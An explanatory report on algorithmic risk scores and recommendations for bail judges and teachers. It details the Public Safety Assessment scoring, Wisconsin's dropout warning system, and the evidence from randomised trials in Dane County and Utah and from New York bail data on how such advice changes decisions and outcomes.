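# Algorithmic decision support for judges and teachers: how it changes their judgement and the outcomes

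## How advice from an algorithm reaches a judge or a teacher

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, a recommendation or a draft while that person keeps the final decision. American courts use it mainly to predict what a defendant will do once out of jail, such as miss a court date or commit a new crime. Schools use it to flag students who may drop out, suggest marks, prompt teachers during lessons and identify essays that a machine may have written. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found algorithms in use somewhere in the criminal justice system of every US state. Researchers have studied the court tools for longer and with stronger study designs than the classroom tools, so much of the evidence below comes from courts.

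### What the judge and the teacher decide

A bail hearing comes soon after an arrest, long before any finding of guilt. The judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return or must first deposit money with the court, and whether conditions apply. In Dane County, Wisconsin, courts can attach conditions such as supervision, drug testing and no-contact orders to either kind of release. A defendant who cannot raise the money stays in jail. In 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides*). Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

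Judges make bail decisions quickly. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report that the bail hearings they observed in Dane County typically lasted three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 people appearing in an afternoon.

Teachers decide what mark to give a piece of work, which students get extra help, which class or course level a student enters, and whether to accuse someone of cheating. A teacher makes far more of these decisions than a judge makes bail decisions, and usually knows the student better than the judge knows the defendant.

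### A bail case from record to outcome

Algorithmic decision support involves five steps: recorded data, a prediction, a recommendation, a human decision and an outcome. WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) describes a Dane County court case that includes all five.

Before a bail hearing, county employees called assessors look up facts such as the defendant's pending cases and missed court dates in state and national criminal databases, then type them into a program. Eddie Armstrong, 27, for example, had spent 11 days in jail when he came before Commissioner Brian Asmus, the judicial officer hearing bail cases, on 25 May 2018. He had three pending misdemeanour cases, including one from a fight in which, according to the complaint, he threw his fiancée to the floor and punched her. He had also missed a court date.

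**Prediction.** The program calculates the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail instrument that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, paid researchers to build. They developed it on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested it on another 500,000, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), from the programme that supports courts in using the tool. The PSA has nine factors, covering age, the current charge and criminal history. It leaves out race, ethnicity and geography, as Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) points out. Each factor earns whole-number points, and the points add up to a separate total for each of three events. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes the full scheme:

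| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
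| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The program then converts two of the totals to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 means the highest risk:

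| Scaled score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a missed hearing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| Points for a new arrest | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

A defendant who scores four or more points on the scale for a new violent arrest gets a "violence flag". A clerk could work out the scores on paper, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand because people make mistakes.

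Armstrong scored 4 for missing a hearing and 3 for a new arrest, with no flag. WisContext published only these results, but the scoring rules produce them if he had no earlier convictions. His pending charge and one recent missed hearing give 1 + 2 = 3 points on the missed-hearing scale, which converts to a score of 4, and 3 + 1 = 4 points on the new-arrest scale, which converts to a score of 3. A single old misdemeanour conviction would have raised his new-arrest score to 4. Even if the assessor counted the fight as a violent offence, he would have had only three of the four points needed for the flag.

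These scores rank people but do not give a probability, and a court that has just adopted the PSA cannot yet know how often its own defendants who score 4 miss hearings.

**Recommendation.** A separate local rule, not the PSA itself, turns the scores into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains how a county makes this rule. A committee of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff and others draws a grid with one score along each side and writes a level of release into each box. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, for example, has five risk levels, and a violence flag moves a defendant up by one. Dane County's rule, called the Decision Making Framework, had four possible recommendations: a signature bond, or cash bail of up to $500, $501 to $2,500, or more than $2,500. With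 a signature bond, the defendant pays no deposit and owes the named sum only after breaking the terms. The county seldom tried to collect it.

The grid reflects the committee's views about how much risk to accept and how to respond to it, so two counties can recommend different things for the same pair of scores. Many counties add a line about the charge, because someone with a clean record who is accused of a first-degree violent offence will score very low. A county can also change its rule while the score stays the same. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021), a presentation for Dane County, advised against recommending detention in any such grid. Press accounts often confuse the score with the rule. WisContext wrote that the PSA recommended a signature bond without conditions for Armstrong, but the recommendation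 came from the county's rule. The distinction matters in practice. Kentucky judges already had risk levels, and Albright found that adding recommendations changed their decisions.

The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the public defender asked for a signature bond. Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", so Armstrong went home.

Another commissioner might have used the same sheet differently. Jason Hanson, who heard most of the county's bail cases in those years, told Greiner and colleagues that he started with the missed-hearing score and the missed hearings behind it, then checked for a pending case, and then looked at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought was too coarse. He also gave the recommendation less weight because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards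 that people may not have had time to prepare for.

**Outcome.** Armstrong came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record. In October he missed a 10 a.m. hearing that he believed was in the afternoon. He arrived later that day, and the court cancelled the warrant it had planned. This probably doesn't count as a failure to appear, because the PSA's definition requires both a missed hearing and a warrant or similar response from the court. If the court had issued the warrant before he arrived, the same mix-up would have been recorded as a failure. If Asmus had set a bail that Armstrong could not pay, nobody would have learned whether he would have come back. Researchers call this gap in the evidence the selective labels problem.

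### A school case

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) scored students in grades 6 to 9 until 12 October 2023, when the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) paused it and took the scores offline. The student in this example is invented, but the rules come from the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

Suppose an eighth-grader missed 22 days of school last year and did badly in the state tests, but never changed schools and had no suspensions. DEWS used all four kinds of record, together with the school attended and, unlike the PSA, demographic attributes, to produce a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. The state set the cutoff at 78.5 and allowed for a margin of error. If this student scored 60 with a margin of 8 points, the highest plausible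 score would be 68, which is below the cutoff, so the dashboard would show "high risk". With a margin of 20 points, the range would include the cutoff and the label would be "moderate".

Choosing such a threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. A higher DEWS threshold flags more students who would have graduated anyway (false positives), and a lower one misses more who will not graduate (false negatives). Wisconsin let schools set their own thresholds.

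At the recommendation step, the dashboard pointed towards a remedy without prescribing one. It rated each area separately, and 22 absences counted as high risk for attendance. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said a school could, for example, respond to this combination of high overall risk and low attendance with a programme to improve attendance. It called the score a "starting point for inquiry". A teacher or counsellor then had to decide whether to act, and might know that the student had missed those weeks for an operation and was now back in class every day. This is private information, meaning a fact available to the person deciding but not to the algorithm.

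The outcome isn't known until more than four years later, and it is hard to interpret. If a flagged student graduates on time, the flag may have been wrong, or the help may have worked.

### Formulas, learned models and drafts

The PSA is simple, as most court tools are. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most current instruments use classical statistics rather than machine learning, in which a program fits its own formula, often a complicated one, to past data. They could identify only one clear exception, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board. Sources disagree about how COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool, works. Albright describes it as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is close to a weighted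 sum. Its maker publishes little, which makes it hard for outsiders to settle the question. Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout was more elaborate than most court tools. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes it as an ensemble, meaning several machine-learning models working together.

Language models, the software behind chatbots, now give judges and teachers a different sort of advice. A judge may get a summary of a case file or a draft order, and a teacher may get draft comments or a proposed mark. This advice has no points table that they can inspect, and no later event shows whether it was right in the way that a court date shows whether a defendant came back.

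### Why agreement proves little

A judge who departs from the recommendation overrides it, as Asmus would have done by ordering the $300 cash bond. Deference means following the recommendation simply because it was given, regardless of one's own view of the case. Someone who finds the arguments evenly balanced can sensibly let a score decide, so Asmus's remark about going along with the assessment may not show deference, although it sounds like it.

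Automation bias is the error of accepting automated advice when other available information shows it is wrong, or of missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the error of rejecting an algorithm's advice when it would have improved the decision.

How often people follow a tool doesn't show whether it changed their decisions or whether the changes were improvements. Suppose two judges each follow it in 95 cases out of 100. Judge A would have decided those 95 the same way without it, so the tool changed nothing. Judge B would have matched it in only 70 and switched in the other 25 because of its advice. If most of those switches replaced a bad decision with a good one, B used the tool well. If the case files showed that the tool was wrong in most of them, B has a serious case of automation bias. The agreement rate is 95% in all three situations. The five cases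 in which each judge overrode the tool are just as hard to interpret, since they could reflect information the tool lacked or simply distrust of it.

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to find out what the judge would have decided without the advice and whether the advice improved the decision.

### Three questions to keep apart

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise their review around whether the advice is accurate, whether it does better than the unaided person, and whether the person decides better with it than without it. In their notation, Y is the event to predict, such as a missed hearing. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded data. The judge's own prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is the case-specific facts missing from the database and ε is noise from fatigue and from striking but uninformative cues.

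Researchers test a tool's accuracy by comparing its prediction, f(X), with the outcome, Y. To find out whether the tool is more accurate than the judge, they check whether f(X) or the judge's assessment, g(X, U, ε), is closer to Y. The answer depends on whether the judge gains more accuracy from the additional information, U, than he or she loses to noise, ε. The two are hard to separate in a courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count a defendant's remorse as potentially useful information and demeanour as noise, but a judge with five minutes may have to infer remorse from demeanour alone.

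To find out whether an algorithm's advice improves judges' decisions, researchers need to compare what judges decide with the advice and without it. Measuring the tool's accuracy is not enough, because a tool that predicts better than every judge could still make decisions worse if judges followed it when it was wrong and overrode it when it was right. Prediction is also only part of a judge's job, since a sentencing judge may care about punishment and deterrence as well as risk.

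The same questions apply to the eighth-grader's flag. Researchers can check whether about 60% of students with a score of 60 graduate on time, and whether the scores identify future dropouts better than the students' teachers would. Neither check shows whether more students graduate in schools that receive the scores. Graduation rates may not rise if, for instance, teachers never open the dashboard.

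## The randomised trial of a bail risk score in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners in Dane County saw the PSA in about half of their bail hearings, chosen at random, and worked without it in the rest. The Access to Justice Lab, a Harvard Law School group that runs experiments in courts, designed the trial with the county. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The trial shows directly what commissioners decide with and without the PSA, but it is harder to measure whether the PSA improves their decisions.

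### The selective labels problem

The main obstacle is the selective labels problem, in which the judge's decisions determine which outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) are recorded. Court records show what people did after getting a signature bond, but not what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, because some of them stayed in jail and others paid and went home with money at stake.

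Collecting more cases doesn't show whether a risk score is accurate, because commissioners choose whom to release partly on information that researchers don't see, such as a lawyer's remark that the defendant has a job and a family in town. If few of the released people with a score of 5 commit new crimes, the score may overstate their risk, or the commissioners may have released only the safest people with that score. To address this problem, some researchers compare lenient judges with strict ones, and others compare courts before and after they adopted a score. The Dane County trial instead randomised whether commissioners received the score in each case.

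### How the county assigned the advice

A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but handed out the printout only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into, because only that employee knew the next number.

The lawyers also received the printout, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the summary of the trial's final report (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The trial therefore compares hearings in which everyone has the score with hearings in which nobody has it, so some of the score's effect could come from what the lawyers argued.

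Commissioners kept the final decision in both groups, so the county never had to release or jail anyone at random. Because the clerks scored every case, researchers know what the recommendation would have been even when nobody in court saw it.

### Comparing error rates that nobody can observe

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use this design to compare the mistakes commissioners make with the PSA and without it. Let D be 1 if the commissioner sets cash bail and 0 if the defendant gets a signature bond. Let Y be 1 if the defendant would go on to cause a problem, such as a new crime, when released without cash bail, and 0 otherwise. Every case falls into one of four boxes:

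| | Signature bond (D = 0) | Cash bail (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Would cause no problem (Y = 0) | Correct release: observed | False positive: hidden |
| Would cause a problem (Y = 1) | False negative: observed | Correct cash bail: hidden |

The false negatives are easy to count, since they are the people who got a signature bond and then caused a problem. The false positives are hidden, but the top row of the table gives a way to reach them. Everyone who would cause no problem got either a signature bond or cash bail:

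P(Y = 0) = P(Y = 0, D = 0) + P(Y = 0, D = 1)

Rearranging gives the share of false positives:

P(Y = 0, D = 1) = P(Y = 0) − P(Y = 0, D = 0)

The last term is the share of correct releases, which researchers can count. P(Y = 0) remains unknown. But it describes the defendants, not the decisions, and random assignment makes the defendants in the two groups alike on average. P(Y = 0) is therefore the same in both groups and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

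change in false positives = correct releases without the PSA − correct releases with the PSA

So if the PSA raises the share of correct releases by 2 points, it must have cut false positives by 2 points. Adding the change in false negatives gives the change in the total error rate, although the error rate itself stays unknown in both groups. (The journal version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prints this step with the sign reversed, but its final theorem is correct.)

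Imai and colleagues' counts from the trial's first year are enough to do the calculation for new crimes. The counts cover only each person's first case.

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime (false negative) | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) | −1.07 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct release) | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) | +0.67 points |
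| False positives | unknown | unknown | −0.67 points |
| Total errors | unknown | unknown | −1.74 points |

With this many cases, chance alone could easily produce an improvement of 1.74 points, because the margin of error is about 7 points in either direction. The same calculation gives a rise in errors of 0.8 points for missed hearings and 2.0 points for new violent crime, which chance could also explain. These counts come from an early version of the records, in which 29% of defendants missed a hearing and 28% committed a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues used corrected records, in which the figures were 18% and 25%, and also found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a margin of 7 points would not rule out an improvement large enough to matter to a court.

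The calculation assumes that the advice affects the defendant only through the commissioner's decision. If the advice also changed what defendants did after getting a signature bond, P(Y = 0) would differ between the two groups and would not cancel.

This could happen if defendants learn their scores and behave differently. Some probably did learn them, since defence lawyers had the printout and commissioners could mention it, as Asmus did in Eddie Armstrong's case, but it is hard to see why that would change many people's behaviour months later. Release conditions are a more serious worry. The county's rule recommended a level of supervision as well as a type of bond, and Ben-Michael and colleagues leave conditions out of their analysis. If the printout led commissioners to supervise some people more closely, a signature bond meant something slightly different when the commissioner had the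 PSA.

### What commissioners did with the recommendation

For the same 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the commissioners' decisions with the recommendations, including the ones that nobody saw:

| Recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
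| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Commissioners agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they did not, so most of the agreement did not depend on the tool. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance and that removed roughly one disagreement in five.

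The share of people given cash bail was almost the same without the printout (25.2%) as with it (25.6%), because the printout made cash bail more common in some cases and less common in others. When the rule recommended cash bail, commissioners set it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the rule recommended a signature bond, they set cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it.

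Greiner and colleagues found a stronger effect on consistency in the same first year. The type and amount of bail varied less among cases with the printout than among cases without it. People who value equal treatment may count this as a benefit in itself, though greater consistency does not necessarily make decisions better.

Imai and colleagues also found hints that the PSA made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. Judging by their counts, the change for women seems to have come almost entirely from non-white women. Commissioners set cash bail for 17 of 81 non-white women without the PSA and 6 of 73 with it, while the rate for white women stayed at about 21%. The numbers are small and were picked from several possible comparisons, so this pattern may well be due to chance.

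### The final results

Danser and colleagues reported on the full trial in January 2024. Commissioners had again moved towards the recommendations. According to the summary, 58% of defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6 got a signature bond when the PSA was unavailable, compared with 45% when it was available. Small cash bail replaced most of the lost signature bonds. The share with bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%, while the share with a higher amount rose from 23% to 25%, a change that was not statistically significant.

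These changes in decisions had no detectable effect on outcomes. Police arrested or cited 28% of defendants for a new crime in cases with the PSA and 27% in cases without it. Danser and colleagues found no significant change in new violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended or their measures of racial fairness.

The summary concludes that the PSA "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong because the summary gives no margins of error. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024), a statistical paper that uses a longer run of the Dane County data, covers 4,445 arrestees. If the final analysis was about that size, the true effect on new crime could still be a rise of 3 percentage points or a fall of 1 or 2. The trial therefore makes a large benefit or harm unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

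### Why outcomes did not change

Danser and colleagues' best guesses at an explanation are that the PSA distinguished poorly between risky and safe defendants and that bail had little influence on what defendants did.

Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high missed-hearing scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The pattern was similar for new crime and new violent crime. This suggests the score predicts poorly, but the selective labels problem affects this comparison too. Commissioners may have released only the most reliable of the high scorers, and high scorers who spent longer in jail had less time to miss a hearing. Either would narrow the gap between high and low scorers even if the score predicted well.

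*Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) rated the PSA poor at predicting missed hearings and fair at predicting new arrests in that county. An inaccurate missed-hearing score would matter a good deal in Dane County, because Commissioner Hanson looked at that score first.

Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would cause a problem on a signature bond but not on, say, a low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either decision. If that is right, even a perfect score could prevent very little crime by helping commissioners decide whom to put on cash bail.

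The 5% estimate is less secure than the trial's main results because the county randomised the printout, not the bail, and nobody can observe the same person under both decisions. The estimate has to assume that people who got cash bail and people who got a signature bond were comparable after adjusting for the facts on record, but the researchers did not have everything that the lawyers told the commissioner. It also assumes that no defendant would commit a new crime only if the judge imposed cash bail, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, call such defendants "backlash". If there are many of them, cash bail prevents even less crime on balance than the 5% suggests.

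Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, the PSA moved 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail deters 5% of those moved from committing a crime, it prevents 0.65 crimes per 100 defendants with that score, far too few for this trial to detect. The deterrable share could be higher among high scorers, but even at 20% the PSA would have prevented fewer than 3 crimes per 100 defendants with that score, and far fewer per 100 defendants overall. The modest size of the shift in decisions is therefore also part of the explanation.

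A better score might help if the current one is weak, but it would do little about crime if bail deters hardly anyone. In that case, the obvious improvement would be to set cash bail less often, which could spare people days in jail with little effect on public safety. Dane County's rule, however, recommended cash bail in 36% of the first-year cases, while commissioners without the printout set it in 25%.

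### The recommendation on its own

Commissioners in the trial did not have to follow the recommendation, but researchers can partly work out how decisions would have turned out if they always had. When a commissioner and the recommendation agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the cases where they disagree help to compare them. In the group without the PSA, commissioners gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the recommendation was cash bail. Researchers can check the records for whether each person committed a new crime, and count the commissioner as wrong if they did and the recommendation as wrong if they did not.

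For another 89 people, the rule recommended a signature bond but the commissioner set cash bail, so nobody knows what they would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range, from assuming that all of these people would have had bad outcomes to assuming that none would. The group with the PSA helps narrow the range because commissioners there gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the rule recommended them.

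For new crime, following the rule in every case would have produced significantly more false positives (cash bail for people who would have committed no crime without it) than the commissioners' decisions did. The difference in false negatives was not significant. The rule's total error rate was significantly higher than the commissioners' for non-white defendants, but not for defendants as a whole. For new violent crime, the 2024 version of the paper reports a significantly higher total error rate for the rule across all defendants. The paper's headline claim that the PSA alone is "less accurate" than the commissioners is therefore well supported for needless cash bail but less so for total error.

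How much this matters depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. Suppose a needless cash bail is w times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. The loss to minimise is:

false negatives + w × false positives

For new crime, the data favour the commissioners over the rule when w is between 1.78 and 100, but are inconclusive for lower values down to 0.01.

This way of counting errors penalises strict rules. Cash bail lowers the expected loss only for a defendant whose chance of causing a problem is above w/(1 + w), which is 50% when the two mistakes count equally. Only 25% of the defendants committed a new crime, so few are likely to exceed that threshold, and a rule that sets cash bail more often will usually look worse. The comparison mainly shows that the county's grid was strict. "PSA alone" here means the county's recommendation, so the scores themselves might have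 done better under a more lenient grid.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing the PSA to a commissioner would reduce errors. Under the best rule they found, commissioners would see it only for defendants with a violence flag and relatively high scores for missed hearings and new crime. This rule would lower the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

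The same method can test any system that produces a recommendation for each case, even one that played no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and told it to act as a Dane County judge and choose between cash bail and release. It was harsher than the commissioners and produced many more false positives. But Llama 3 is an old model, and the researchers used a single prompt, which asked it to set bail if the risks were "too high" without defining "too high". The model also wasn't given the police officer's account of the arrest or the lawyers' arguments. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a current model would recommend, and no evidence of how commissioners would respond, because none of them saw its answers.

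### One county and few decision-makers

The trial included thousands of defendants but very few decision-makers. Hanson heard most of the cases, so the trial largely measures how one man, who distrusted parts of the PSA, used it. A court whose judges relied more heavily on the recommendation could see larger effects, good or bad. During the trial, Dane County also began bringing people to court sooner after arrest and sending more text-message reminders about hearings. These changes applied to both groups, so they don't bias the comparison, but the reminders may have left fewer missed hearings for the score to help prevent.

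The same commissioners heard cases with and without the PSA printout. After seeing hundreds of printouts, a commissioner may start asking about pending charges and recent missed hearings in every case. That would make the cases without the PSA more like those with it, and the trial would understate the PSA's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only each person's first case, partly to limit such spillover, and they cite an earlier check that found no sign of it. But commissioners can still learn from other people's cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines a related problem by simulating judges on the Dane County data and varying how strongly they respond to the score. Differences in how judges respond can bias a trial's estimate of the average effect, although a simulation cannot show how much they did so in this trial.

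Repeat cases also complicate the analysis. Of the 4,445 arrestees in the longer data set, 968 had at least two cases and 315 had at least three. The county assigned the PSA printout by case, so the same person could have one hearing with it and the next without it. If the decision in an earlier case affected whether the person was arrested again, it also affected who appeared in the later data.

### The Utah trial

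The Access to Justice Lab has run similar trials elsewhere, and Danser and colleagues promised a report that combines them. One was planned for Polk and Linn counties in Iowa, but no results from it appear to be public. The first substantial figures from another site came out in June 2026, when Imai, Shin and colleagues used a trial in four Utah counties to illustrate a new statistical method. Their data cover the first arrests of 9,855 people during the study period.

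The Utah trial is a useful comparison because its setting differed from Dane County's. Judges there made the first bail decision from an online file, with no hearing and no lawyers. The trial assigned each defendant, rather than each case, to a group, so no defendant switched groups. The researchers obtained all the documents that the judge saw.

Utah judges were also much stricter than the recommendations, whereas Dane County's commissioners were more lenient. In cases decided without the PSA, the recommendation was release without cash bail 66% of the time, and judges granted it 18% of the time. With the PSA, they granted it in 24% of cases. The same instrument, used with a different local rule and by different judges, moved overall decisions towards release by more than chance would explain.

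The published figures imply that about 16% of defendants in the group without the PSA and about 17% in the group with it were arrested for a new crime within two years, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that cash bail prevents little crime, but it is a weak test because only about 5 more people in every 100 avoided cash bail because of the PSA. Even if cash bail would have deterred a third of them, the share of defendants arrested for a new crime would have risen by less than 2 percentage points, which is close to the smallest change that a trial of this size can reliably detect.

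The Utah figures give less support to the explanation that the score is weak. Among people who got cash bail without the PSA, 14% of those whom the rule would have released committed a new crime, compared with 23% of the others. These are raw rates, and people may have spent different amounts of time in jail, but the difference suggests that the recommendation did separate higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in Utah.

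## How accurate the advice is compared with unaided judges and teachers

The recommendations in Utah separated higher-risk from lower-risk defendants to some extent, but the judges might have done that just as well on their own. To compare the two, researchers need to measure how well a score predicts and work out how well judges predict, which they can't read directly from court records.

### Ranking and calibration

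The usual measure of how well a score ranks people is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who attended. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools put 64 to 73 of every 100 pairs in the right order. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

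The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a tool reported half of everyone's true risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a defendant rated at 20% would have a 40% chance of missing court. Calibration measures this kind of error. A tool is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it rates at 10% miss court, about 20% of those rated at 20%, and so on.

Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. One likely reason is that many court tools, like the PSA, produce scores without percentages. To check calibration, researchers would first have to assign a percentage to each score, and the right percentage varies from court to court. A tool may rank people equally well in two counties, but if half as many defendants miss court in the second, percentages based on the first would be far too high there.

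The simplest way to compare people with a tool is to give both the same facts. In a study by Dressel and Farid, 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. But the participants learned immediately whether each guess was right, which judges don't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. The participants also saw only a few facts, all relevant, whereas judges have to pick the relevant facts out of police reports and lawyers' arguments.

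### Strict and lenient judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared a machine-learning model with real bail decisions, using records of 758,027 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The model used age, current charge and criminal record to predict missed court dates, and was trained on released defendants. The paper uses "crime" to mean a missed court date, the only risk that bail judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

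Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognised it and still thought jail was too harsh. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between these explanations by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

In New York, a case goes largely to whichever judge is working that day, so strict and lenient judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants on average within the same month and day of the week. If judges agreed about who was risky and differed only in how much risk they would accept, a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of the defendants the lenient judge would release.

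The judges did not jail defendants strictly in order of risk. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next most lenient fifth jailed 66 more people in every 1,000. All 66 could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only 22 did.

This comparison avoids much of the selective labels problem because the extra people to jail are chosen from those whom lenient judges released, and the records show what those people did. The second group of judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9% by jailing the extra 66. Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%. Jailing 28 more people per 1,000 in that order would have been enough to achieve the 9.9% reduction.

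The comparison would be misleading if the most lenient judges were unusually good at using private information. The people they released would then be safer than their records suggested, and a model trained on them would predict too few missed court dates for defendants released by stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model, and its predictions for the stricter judges' defendants were about right.

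The model's AUC was 0.707, which is within the range for existing pretrial instruments. The model could still improve on the judges' decisions because the judges ranked defendants poorly. How much a score can improve decisions depends on how well the judge already ranks defendants, as well as on the score's accuracy.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing defendants in order, starting with those it predicted judges were most likely to release, would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. The model had no access to the judges' private information (U in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation), but it averaged out their noise (ε), so this result suggests that the judges lost more accuracy to noise than they gained from private information. The judges also seem to have given too much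 weight to the current charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the judges tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

These judges received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the study does not compare the model with entirely unaided judges.

### Why the simulated gains are not a forecast

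Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated a court that released people strictly in order of predicted risk, lowest first. The simulated court had up to 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same share of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed court dates. Per 100 defendants, the largest reductions were from about 11 missed court dates to 8.5, or from 26 people jailed to 15.

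Unlike the comparison of strict and lenient judges, this simulation releases some people whom judges jailed, so its results depend on an assumption about how they would have behaved. The main estimate assumes they would have behaved like released people with similar records. The working paper also reports results under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The gains are then smaller but still substantial, at about 14% fewer missed court dates or 18.5% fewer people jailed.

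The simulated rule ranked people only by their risk of missing court, but it also reduced re-arrests by 11% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13%. So it would still have done better than the judges if they were trying to prevent new crimes, whatever the law told them to consider.

The simulation assumes that judges follow every recommendation, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that only a trial could show the actual effect of the advice. In Dane County, seeing the PSA removed about one in five of commissioners' disagreements with the recommendation. If New York judges had given up a random fifth of their disagreements with the model, the 24.7% reduction would have been about 5%. The true figure would depend on which disagreements they gave up.

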